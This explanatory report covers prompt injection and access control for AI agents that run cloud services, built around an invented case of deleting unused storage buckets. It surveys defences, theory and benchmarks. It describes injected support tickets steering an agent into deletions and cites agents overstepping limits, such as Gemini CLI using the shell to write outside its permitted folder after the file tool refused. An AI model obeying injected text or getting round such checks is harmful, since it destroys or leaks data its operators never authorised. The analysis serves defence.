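# Prompt injection and access control when natural language operates cloud services

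## How typed, spoken and shown requests become cloud operations

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022, when most language models only wrote text. It now affects cloud computing because people run cloud services through agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them change things outside the conversation. A person types, says or shows what they want, and the agent turns the request into operations on storage, databases and servers. Access control rules determine which identity may perform which operation, so they limit what the agent can do to the company's data. The damage an injected instruction can do therefore depends on what input reaches the model and which operations the model's identity may perform.

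### Cloud services and the older ways of running them

A cloud service is computing power, storage or software that a company rents over the internet instead of running it on its own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest provider, and Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud are among its main competitors. AWS began in 2006 with a storage product called S3, according to The Next Platform's *The Systems of the Future Will Be Conversational*. S3 customers keep files in named containers called buckets. The same account may also hold rented servers, databases, alarms that monitor the servers, and logs of activity across all of these.

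Each service has a programming interface (API), a fixed list of operations that software can request by name, such as creating a bucket, listing its contents or deleting it. A request that doesn't match an operation on the list fails. AWS has more than 15,000 such operations.

The other established interfaces are easier ways to use the same list. The web console offers buttons and forms. The command line takes typed commands with fixed spelling and word order. A configuration file describes the resources that should exist, and a tool such as AWS CloudFormation compares that description with the account and makes the API calls needed to make the account match.

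All of these take considerable effort to use. In 2024, AWS presented chat as an alternative on its developer blog, complaining that customers could not get a quick overview of their own resources without writing scripts or clicking through the console. Agarwal, Barroso and colleagues, most of them at IBM, had made a related complaint in *Project CLAI* (2020). They argued that graphical interfaces rarely keep pace with new features, so people have to use the command line, including programmers who know little about running servers.

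| Interface | What the person supplies | Who settles the exact operation | What happens to a vague request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web console | Clicks and form entries | The person | No button matches it |
| Command line | A command in fixed syntax | The person | An error message |
| Configuration file | A description of the wanted end state | The person sets the end state, a tool works out the steps | An error, or a change plan that someone can read first |
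| API | A call written into a program | The programmer | An error message |
| Assistant | A sentence, a recording, a picture | The model | The model picks a reading, or asks |

### Identities, roles and tokens

A cloud provider checks who sent a request and what that sender may do, but it cannot judge whether the request is wise. In AWS, Identity and Access Management (IAM) does this checking. AWS's *Identity and Access Management for Amazon Q Developer in chat applications* divides the job into authentication (who can sign in) and authorisation (who has permission).

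Administrators write permissions as policies. Each rule in a policy has an effect (allow or deny), an action, and the resource the action applies to, and it may have a condition. Rules can be narrow. For example, one in AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* allows AWS's operations agent to send measurements to the monitoring service CloudWatch, but only under the agent's own label. If no rule allows an action, AWS refuses it.

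A role is an identity that belongs to no particular person. People and programs that take on a role receive temporary credentials. AWS (2026) presents roles as the way to avoid hardcoded access keys, which are long-lived keys that programmers paste into code and that anyone who copies the code can use. An agent runs under a role called its execution role. Security engineers try to limit every role to the permissions its task needs, a rule called least privilege.

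Two further standards connect assistants to cloud services. OAuth lets a person allow one application to use another on their behalf without handing over a password. The person approves a stated range of access, and the first application receives a token that represents that approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, standardises how models connect to tools. A server describes its tools in a common format, and any compatible assistant can call them.

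MCP supports OAuth, but AWS has its own method of signing requests. In its news blog post on the AWS MCP Server, AWS tells users to run a small proxy program that translates between the two. The assistant then uses the credentials the engineer already keeps on the laptop.

### One request, step by step

Take an invented company whose AWS account holds 40 buckets, 6 of them unused. An engineer says to the company's assistant: "delete the storage we no longer use." The assistant also reads the company's support queue, to which outsiders can write, and its execution role may delete any bucket. (S3 refuses to delete a bucket that still contains files. Deleting a bucket here includes emptying it.)

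The engineer's device first captures the request. Typed text needs no further treatment, but speech can be handled by two designs. In the older one, one program transcribes the recording and a separate program works out what the engineer is asking for. In *Designing Voice-Controllable APIs*, Sulír and Porubän (2020) assumed that a third party would handle transcription and studied only the step from sentence to API call.

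Speech-to-speech models take in audio and answer in audio. AWS introduced one, Amazon Nova 2 Sonic, around its re:Invent conference in 2025, and by October 2026 its weekly roundup listed a version 2.5. If a system transcribes speech first, software can log and inspect the text before the model receives it. With direct audio, the model also receives background voices and noise, and any transcript is a by-product that may differ from what the model acted on. For a camera or a shared screen, software typically takes still frames from the stream and sends them to the model along with the user's words.

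The engineer's sentence is a small part of what the model processes. The software surrounds it with the model provider's rules, the company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call this layering a "prompt stack", with the model provider at the top, application developers below it and end users at the bottom. They add that the parties who write the layers do not fully see one another's text.

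Models learn in training to rank the layers of instructions, but researchers dispute how well this works. Neumann and her co-authors reviewed 287 papers on what system-level instructions (the standing orders above the user's request) achieve, and found contradictory claims. Some studies report fewer unsafe outputs when the instructions spell out values, while others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety directives. In the invented company, a standing order never to delete a bucket without asking would make a deletion less likely, whereas a deny rule in IAM would make it impossible for that role.

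To find out which storage is unused, the model requests a list of the account's buckets. It does this by emitting a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. AWS (2025) described this step when it released a developer preview of its API MCP Server, saying that the model translates the natural-language request into a valid command and the server executes it.

In the later AWS MCP Server, one tool, "call_aws", can run any of the roughly 15,000 operations. Another tool takes a short Python script from the model and runs it in an isolated environment with no network access but with the user's permissions. A single call to this second tool can chain many cloud operations. For example, a script that loops over 40 buckets takes only a few lines.

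Each operation reaches AWS as an API request with credentials attached, and AWS checks it against the policies of the execution role. The invented company's role is allowed to list and delete buckets, so AWS permits all 40 deletions. The check does not consider the engineer's sentence or the chain of text that led the model from that sentence to the request. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, director of applied science in AWS Identity, on the intended division of labour at re:Invent in 2026: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." This arrangement protects the company only to the extent that whoever wrote the permissions anticipated the agent's plan.

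AWS then runs the operation and returns the result, which is added to the text the model processes in the next round. This loop repeats as the assistant lists the buckets, reads their labels and access logs, searches the support queue for customers who still ask for files in them, and deletes what it has classed as unused.

Many assistants interrupt the loop with an approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm an action before the agent performs it. In AWS's demonstration, the coding assistant Claude Code asked for permission even to search the documentation. The logging service CloudTrail records the API calls, and separate metrics let an administrator distinguish the MCP server's calls from those people made directly.

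### What changes for the person asking

Software that turned sentences into API calls existed before anyone connected large language models to the cloud, and a comparison with it shows what is new. In Sulír and Porubän's design of 2020, a developer first marks the functions that voice may reach. The program searches the sentence for the values each function needs and drops any function whose required values are missing. It scores the remaining functions by their overlap with the sentence,

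|W_M ∩ W_S| / |W_M ∪ W_S|,

where W_M is the set of words in the function's name and W_S the set of words in the sentence, leaving out any values already matched. The function with the highest score runs. If there is a tie, or if no score passes a threshold such as 0.2, the program asks the user to rephrase.

The engineer's request has seven words and the function name "delete bucket" has two. They share only "delete", so this method gives a score of 1/8, or 0.125, which is below the threshold. A developer could raise the score to 2/7, about 0.29, by registering "storage" as a synonym for "bucket". But the request doesn't give a bucket's name, so a function that requires one would be ruled out anyway. The old program would have deleted nothing, because it could not interpret the request. Its designers had not yet measured its accuracy, and they expected trouble with larger APIs.

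A language model will usually pick one interpretation of an ambiguous request. "Storage" might mean only buckets, or also disks and old backups. "We" might mean the engineer's team or the whole company. "No longer use" could mean that nobody has opened the files for 90 days, that the project has ended, or that the bucket has no listed owner. A bucket of annual tax records looks unused for eleven months of the year. An experienced engineer resolves these ambiguities before typing a command, but with an assistant, the model may resolve them, and the engineer may learn which interpretation it used only from the result.

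Earlier command-line assistants involved the user more directly in each operation. When someone typed a request in ordinary language, Project CLAI displayed a proposed command and waited for the user to accept it, reject it or ask for an explanation. This safeguard relied on users being able to read the command, and CLAI's users already worked in a terminal. CLAI also extended to the cloud, with one module that used automated planning to write scripts for deploying applications with Docker and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for packaging and running software.

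Current products aim at a wider public. Amazon (2026) advertises the autonomous agents in Quick, its workplace assistant, as needing no coding and being "accessible to anyone"; its examples include an agent that processes orders as they come in. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, had predicted in a keynote looking ahead to 2020 that conversation would become the main interface to his audience's systems and open them to far more people. This matters for access control because the person who makes a request may be unable to recognise a wrong operation even when the assistant displays it.

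Speed also makes supervision harder, because no one can read queries as fast as an agent issues them. In *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, Furrier (2026) contrasts a human analyst, who sends a query, studies the answer and then decides on the next, with an agent that splits the same job into hundreds or thousands of queries and runs them at once.

Spoken and visual requests can include material from people other than the user. A text box takes in what the user types or pastes, while a microphone can also pick up colleagues, a caller on loudspeaker or a video playing at the next desk. A camera pointed at a faulty server also shows the notes stuck to the rack, and a shared screen shows incoming mail, chat notifications and any open web page. This additional material is untrusted content, meaning anything the model reads, hears or sees that neither the user nor the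 operator of the service wrote or said. Assistants with typed interfaces also take in untrusted content when they fetch files and tickets on their own, but it arrives through tools that an administrator has connected and can list.

### How far the assistants have spread

AWS's announcements show fairly closely how the assistants gained their powers, beginning with commands entered in chat. According to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Q Developer in chat applications permissions*, members of a connected chat channel could use the full range of command-line commands from 28 November 2021, and so might create, change and delete resources. AWS evidently saw the danger, because by default it attached a policy to existing set-ups that limited them to the earlier, narrower range of commands until an administrator removed the policy.

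Then, in July 2024, AWS began letting customers use ordinary language to ask its assistant, Amazon Q Developer, to list an account's buckets or show which server an alarm monitored (AWS, 2024). A year later, AWS's *Introducing agentic capabilities for Amazon Q Developer Chat* (2025) announced that the assistant could also troubleshoot in several steps, in the console and in the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams.

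In July, AWS (2025) gave the same chat access to the contents of the account, including receipts stored in a bucket, records in a database table and log entries. Until then, the assistant had mostly handled facts about resources, such as names, settings and connections. This extension matters more for prompt injection because customers, suppliers and members of the public write much of the content of files and logs.

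Assistants gained the ability to change cloud resources at about the same time, through MCP. The July 2025 API server could create and modify resources as well as inspect them. In November, AWS (2025) previewed a combined server that would let users ask an assistant to host a website, set up servers or configure alarms. AWS (2026) announced its general availability on 6 May. It works with coding assistants from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the editor Cursor, so the model that interprets a request may come from a different company than the cloud provider that executes it.

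Since February 2026, the console chat can also answer with tables of resources and charts of costs. AWS's *Amazon announces generative AI-based artifacts in Amazon Q Developer* (2026) describes this change, using a search for buckets by tag as the example. AWS's *Chatting about your resources with Amazon Q Developer* notes that the feature is now part of a product called the AWS assistant in the console but keeps its old name in chat applications.

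According to AWS's product page, Amazon Q users have the same access to account and billing information as their existing role gives them. A junior employee therefore can't see more of this information through the chat than through the console, while an administrator's chat starts with the administrator's access.

Google and Microsoft have released assistants for their own clouds, called Gemini Cloud Assist and Copilot in Azure. Both follow the same general pattern, with a chat panel beside the console and answers drawn from the customer's own resources.

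Few usage figures are available. Amazon reported in 2026 that the number of tasks agents perform on AgentCore, its platform for running agents, had grown fifteenfold in six months. It gave no starting number, and the count covers every kind of task, including writing golf coverage for the PGA Tour, so the share that involves operating cloud resources is unknown. The same announcement is more specific about one customer, Southwest Airlines, where more than 2,700 developers use Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. It lists generating cloud infrastructure among the uses. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Furrier that agents are "the super users of the cloud today." He has a commercial interest in that claim and it is not a measurement, but the products AWS has built around it suggest that the company believes it.

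Voice and video lag behind typing as ways to operate cloud services. AWS's examples for operating an account are typed questions and requests, and it markets its voice model, Nova 2 Sonic, for conversation and telephone service. The closest thing to mobile administration is Kiro's iPhone app, which lets a developer start a project, steer an agent and approve changes.

Live video has spread mainly through consumer assistants. OpenAI began letting users of ChatGPT's voice mode share a camera or screen in December 2024, and Google followed with Gemini Live in 2025. Amazon's figures don't separate spoken requests from typed ones, so they don't show how many engineers operate their cloud accounts by voice. Starting is easy, however, because any phone or laptop can dictate into a chat box, and an MCP server receives the same tool call whether the request was spoken or typed.

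### The support queue

The request in the invented company can go wrong without any malice. If the assistant counts the tax records as unused, it will ask AWS to delete seven buckets instead of six, and AWS will do so because the role covers all 40. The engineer's task doesn't require permission to delete the other 34, and granting it increases the damage a mistake can do.

The ticket queue contains text written by people outside the company. The assistant has good reason to consult it, because a customer's request for an old invoice is evidence that somebody still needs the bucket where the invoices are stored. But the ticket's text enters the same context as the engineer's request. If a ticket includes wording that the model treats as an instruction about which buckets to remove, and the model follows it, that is indirect prompt injection, meaning prompt injection that arrives in content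 the model processes, such as a ticket, log entry, web page or recording. The ticket's author needs no account at the company and no password, because the assistant supplies the authority. Computer security has long called a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

The injected deletion and the legitimate one look the same in AWS because both use the same role with valid credentials and name a bucket that the role may delete. CloudTrail shows which role made the call and when, but not the ticket that prompted it, because the ticket is not part of the API request.

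Least privilege calls for a narrower role that can delete only the 6 unused buckets, which would limit the loss. But nobody had a list of those buckets when the engineer spoke. The assistant had to compile the list as part of its job, using material that includes the support queue.

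## Theoretical arguments about commands, data and borrowed authority

A support ticket can influence which buckets the invented company's assistant deletes because the model processes the ticket and the engineer's request in the same way. Software joins the company's instructions, the request and the tickets into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether the engineer or a stranger typed it.

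A calculation called attention then mixes information between positions in the sequence. To compute its next output, the model takes a weighted sum over everything that came earlier. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum by the origin of the text. In simplified notation,

h = Σ_{j∈T} α_j v_j + Σ_{j∈U} α_j v_j,

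where T is the set of positions that hold trusted text, U the set that hold untrusted text, v_j the information at position j and α_j its weight. The split exists only on paper. The model adds everything together, and nothing in the result h marks which part came from a ticket. The tickets would have no influence at all if every weight in the U sum were zero, but then the assistant couldn't use them to find out which files customers still need.

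### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a problem databases once had that looks similar. Programs query most databases in SQL. If a careless programmer builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database engine settles the command's structure before it fills the gap, so the input can only be a value to store or compare.

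In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He had noticed that experienced web developers expected prompt injection to have a remedy equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database engine already handles instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to favour instructions over data, or marking some text as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that developers should reduce its likelihood and impact.

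The two kinds of data are also used differently. A name in a database query only has to be stored or matched, whereas a ticket has to affect the assistant's decision about which buckets to keep. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a paper on data passing between apps in a chat assistant, argues that no schema or fixed policy language can reliably separate a harmless free-text result from an instruction disguised as one. A ticket could also cause harm without containing an instruction. If it falsely reports that a project has ended, an assistant that treats it purely as information may still delete the project's files.

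Even the complete remedy for SQL injection took a long time to spread. According to David C, people described the attacks in the 1990s, they peaked around 2010, and defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most applications without planning for injection.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can misuse borrowed authority, using an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed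 the request because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence. From then on, Hardy explained, the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. Checking file names would not have worked, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

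Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write debugging output there.

In the invented company, AWS corresponds to Tymshare's operating system and the execution role to the compiler's licence. A stranger who names a bucket in a ticket has no permission to delete it, but the assistant can pass the name to AWS using the role's permission, as the compiler passed on the name of the billing file. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

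The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler was. A programmer could rewrite the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each file. A model can also generate such a specification, but it does so from the same mixed sequence, which includes the tickets. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

Capabilities would still help. If the engineer's team owns 12 of the 40 buckets, the engineer could give the assistant capabilities for only those 12, so nothing written in a ticket could make it delete anything in the other 28. The assistant would still choose what to delete within the 12.

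### Routes into the model, and mistakes without an attacker

Untrusted text can reach a model in several ways, which differ in who can use them and how long the text stays in the system.

| Route | Who supplies the text | Example in the invented company | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The person using the assistant | An employee words a request to get round the operator's rules | One conversation |
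| Retrieved content | Anyone whose writing the assistant fetches | A customer's ticket | As long as the assistant can fetch it |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes or alters a connected tool | The description of an add-on for cost reports | As long as the tool stays connected |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text has reached the assistant's notes | A note the assistant saved last month while handling a ticket | Until someone removes every copy |
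| Another agent | An agent that has taken in untrusted content | A support agent's summary of the week's tickets | As long as the summary stays in use |

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue for sorting attacks by where they enter a system, because a defender can't tell from an attack's name which boundary failed. They also note that real attacks often combine routes. For instance, a ticket could influence a note, which could influence what the assistant tells another agent a month later.

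Direct injection matters less for cloud access than its prominence in public discussion suggests. If the assistant runs under the employee's own role, tricking it gives the employee no access beyond what that role already allows. The employee can gain extra access when a company runs everyone's assistant under one shared, more powerful role. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its provider's safety rules, but a model can be tricked into deleting a bucket without breaking any of those rules.

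Tool descriptions enter the model's context before any tool is called, so even an unused tool can influence what the model does with the others. The descriptions are easy to overlook because administrators tend to think of a tool as acting only when called.

A wrong deletion can also happen without hostile text. Suppose the engineer asks for the unused storage and means 6 buckets, while a colleague types the same sentence and means 7, including the archive of a closed office. An assistant that has only the sentence must treat both requests alike, so at least one of them gets the wrong result. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. They treat language as a channel with limited capacity. When a family of tasks contains more information than the channel can carry, some different tasks look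 identical to the model, so its error rate cannot fall below a certain level, even with more data or a larger model.

Forty buckets allow 2^40 possible selections, about 1.1 trillion, and the engineer's seven-word request leaves the model to guess which one was meant. Most of those selections are absurd, and a capable model will usually guess a sensible one, but that guess will be wrong for someone who wanted something unusual.

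Mguni and colleagues suggest supplementing the prompt with other sources of information, such as external memory. For the assistant, those sources include labels, logs and tickets, some of which outsiders write. Reading them makes the assistant less likely to misunderstand a request, but it also makes an injection more likely.

### What an attacker can reach

A simple argument about sets puts an upper limit on the damage. Assume that untrusted content can steer the model to any tool call. Let R be the set of calls the execution role permits, and B the set of calls that some check outside the model blocks. The attacker can then reach

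R \ B,

meaning every call in R that is not in B.

In the invented company, R includes 40 deletions. If B is empty, the attacker can reach all 40, including those of the 34 buckets still in use. Suppose the company adds a policy engine (software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules) and sets it to refuse deletion of any bucket opened in the past 90 days. If that rule covers 31 buckets, the attacker can reach 9: the 6 unused ones and 3 that people need but seldom open, such as the tax records. A standing order in the prompt adds nothing to B, so on its own it would leave the limit at 40.

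David C states the same limit in words, writing that the impact of an injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant would lose its power to delete as soon as it opened the support queue, because the people who write tickets don't have that power. The company would then need another way to carry out the deletions the engineer asked for.

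Counting individual calls can understate the danger, because calls that are harmless separately can do harm in sequence. For example, an agent that reads invoices and answers customers can send one customer's invoice to another. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal analysis, therefore compares whole runs of an agent with what a reference version of it could do. One of its tests considers two runs with the same trusted input but different effects. The agent fails if one of them makes more calls to a tool than the reference could still make. If the reference would delete at most 6 buckets, an agent that deletes a seventh fails. An agent that deletes 6 wrong buckets would stay within this limit, so the test can show that an agent is insecure but not that it is secure.

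### How small chances accumulate

The set argument assumes that steering always works. If it works only rarely, the attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. An attacker can easily submit a hundred support tickets with a script.

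This is why Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A hundred copies of one ticket might all succeed or all fail for the same reason, in which case the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do much better than 63%. If we know only that the average success rate is 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anything from 1% to 100%. Repeated attempts also leave traces, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an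 attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even if nobody can be sure of keeping hostile instructions from working, designers can still control which powers an agent has at the same time. Under Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule for data theft, an agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. The invented company's assistant meets all three conditions if it can read customers' invoices and can read and answer tickets. Removing any one of them breaks the path by which an invoice could reach a stranger. Willison addressed the rule to users as well as developers because MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no single vendor sees the combination.

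The trifecta doesn't cover the deletion of buckets, which requires no outward communication. Later in 2025, Willison, in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged that his rule dealt only with stolen data and welcomed a broader one from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
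- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta modelled the rule partly on a guideline for the Chromium browser, first added in 2019. The guideline, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*, lets code combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

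The company could comply by keeping the assistant away from the support queue (B and C), letting it practise on a test account (A and C), or letting it read everything but having a person confirm each deletion (A and B). Without the queue, however, the assistant loses its evidence about which files customers need. Practising on a test account leaves the real storage unchanged, and confirmation helps only if the person can recognise a wrong bucket.

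Willison soon objected that A and C together, which Meta's diagram had labelled "safe", could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but someone must now decide which systems matter. A team that classes a bucket of old tax records as unimportant can follow the rule and still lose them.

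Meta acknowledges other limits of the rule. A user may confirm a warning without reading it, and background jobs have nobody to ask for confirmation. The rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an assistant that never sees a ticket could still misread the engineer's request and delete a seventh bucket. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also applies within a session and assumes that untrusted text doesn't pass to the next one, but an agent with memory can carry that text over.

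### The comparison with operating systems

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compares agents with operating systems to examine what agents lack. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode. An operating system reserves it for its own core and runs ordinary programs with fewer powers. Coding agents now do much of an operating system's work, such as managing files, starting programs, loading extensions and saving their state. But by default, the model's output runs with the user's full authority, even when the model is following instructions from a downloaded file instead of the user.

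The researchers listed 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems. They looked for an equivalent of each in agents' documentation and source code, and in the research literature. Because the list came from outside the field, it could reveal gaps that no known attack had exposed.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading files |
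| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model or another path avoids the check | 26 | A file tool's location check, which a shell command avoids |
| Missing | The researchers found no equivalent | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 | An activity log the agent can rewrite |

Of the mechanisms on the list, 65 (56%) are missing, and most of those are protections, such as separate privilege levels and limits on resources. The count gives a privilege boundary the same weight as a debugger, so it is a better measure of how incomplete agents are as operating systems than of how dangerous they are. The researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms only by their own analysis of documentation and design.

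Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. They calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. But they chose the 25 because they could be tested and the documentation hadn't settled them, so that rate may not hold for the others.

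Some tests show how the memory and agent-to-agent routes work. All three products loaded text from an agent's memory file into the model's input at the next session, and deleting the file left copies in the session record. In all 45 runs, sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a job, could write outside the permitted folder exactly when their parent could. Access checks also applied tool by tool. In all five runs of one test, the model in Gemini CLI used the command shell to write a file outside that folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

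The researchers judge defences by criteria that the computer scientist James Anderson set out in 1972. A check must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by what it governs, and simple enough to verify. They find that rules in a prompt fail all three criteria.

A cloud account is better protected in this respect than a developer's laptop. AWS checks a request against the role's policies whichever tool sends it, so the agent can't avoid IAM by switching tools. AWS also writes the CloudTrail record outside the agent's environment, although a role allowed to delete any bucket might be able to delete the one where the company keeps its copies. But IAM cannot distinguish an injected request from a legitimate one.

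### Whether a model could learn the boundary

Pant and colleagues argue that training cannot guarantee a boundary. The property they want is that a model's decisions about tools and refusals stay the same when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning. Their proof begins with the difficulty of telling trusted from untrusted text by its internal representation. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of

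½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. They add that untrusted text enters the computation behind each decision, as the sum at the start of this section shows, and that training covers only finitely many of the countless ways to express one meaning.

The last step supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that perfect prevention is impossible. Training covers only some wordings, so training alone can't guarantee that the model handles all the others correctly, but this doesn't show that the model handles any of them wrongly.

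Their own experiment doesn't close the gap. They tried five kinds of injection on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The injected text changed the length and wording of some answers, but both models refused every time.

The theorem exempts systems that separate the two kinds of text by construction, including those that attach a permanent label of origin to each token. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) presents a model with such labels. The application marks each token as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an outside source. The model adds a learned vector for the origin to the token's embedding, and a learned adjustment in attention reduces how much the assistant's output draws on outside text. After two stages of training, the attack success rate was near zero on four datasets, some unlike the training data, and the model followed ordinary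 instructions about as well as before. It also withstood attacks designed with full access to its internals.

The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both hold that the label must come from outside the text, where an attacker can't forge it. They leave open whether training a model to respond to a reliable label is good enough, since Zhang's model still learned what the labels mean from a finite number of examples.

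The labels can also be wrong. If the engineer pastes a ticket into the chat, the application will label it as the user's words, and it may do the same with a colleague's voice in the background of a spoken request. When the assistant summarises a ticket, the application labels the summary as the assistant's text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over how the application assigns labels, but these mistakes can happen without that control.

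Some developers hope agents can come closer to human judgement about which instructions to follow. People also read instructions and information in one stream, yet most office workers don't follow every instruction that arrives in the mail. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the long-term goal was an agent that users could trust like a competent, security-aware colleague, but he called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Willison, who quotes him, answers that a colleague, unlike software, faces consequences for abusing that trust. He has become more doubtful since a test of 12 published defences, most of which failed against more than 90% of attacks adapted to them.

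Neither side's theory gives the rate at which injections succeed. Pant's theorem would be equally true of a model that obeyed one hostile ticket in ten and one that obeyed one in ten billion. A company receiving 100 hostile tickets a day could expect about ten successful injections daily with the first model, and one in roughly 270,000 years with the second. The number of hostile tickets depends on how many people want to damage the company or obtain its data, and no analysis of the model's architecture can predict that number.

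## Experiments with written attacks and with agents that overstep

Theory doesn't settle how often an agent obeys hostile text, so researchers estimate the rate with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. To test the invented company's assistant, researchers would build a simulated account with 40 fake buckets, along with labels, logs, a support queue and software that answers each tool call as AWS would. They would give the assistant the engineer's request and plant a ticket written to make the assistant delete a particular bucket that is still in use.

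When the assistant stops, a program checks whether the 6 unused buckets are gone, which was the engineer's goal, and separately whether the attacker's chosen bucket is gone. The researchers then reset the account and try another combination of task and ticket.

Many such runs give a task completion rate and an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The attack success rate means little without the completion rate, because an assistant that never deletes anything would resist every attack in this test and be useless. Similarly, in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a simulated study of agents that exceed the scope given to them, the Chinese model GLM-5 committed no violations under two of the conditions, partly because it returned empty text in 28–35% of its calls there.

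### From demonstrations to measured rates

The early experiments were demonstrations. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, showed that text on a web page could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat and several test applications they had built on GPT-4. Their examples included data theft and injected text that spreads from one application to another. This proved the attacks were possible, but a demonstration can't show how often an attack works or how much a defence helps.

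*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with every goal from the same environment gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

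When the AgentDojo benchmark came out, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a detector screened what the tools returned. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because a weak model may try to follow the attacker's instruction and fail, which the benchmark counts as a successful defence.

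The security company PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks rely on simplified scenarios and on old attacks that no longer work against the leading models. Its *FrontierBreach* starts from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and adds attacks modelled on ones the company's researchers have discovered. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy while the attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate a system.

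### Defences in and around the model

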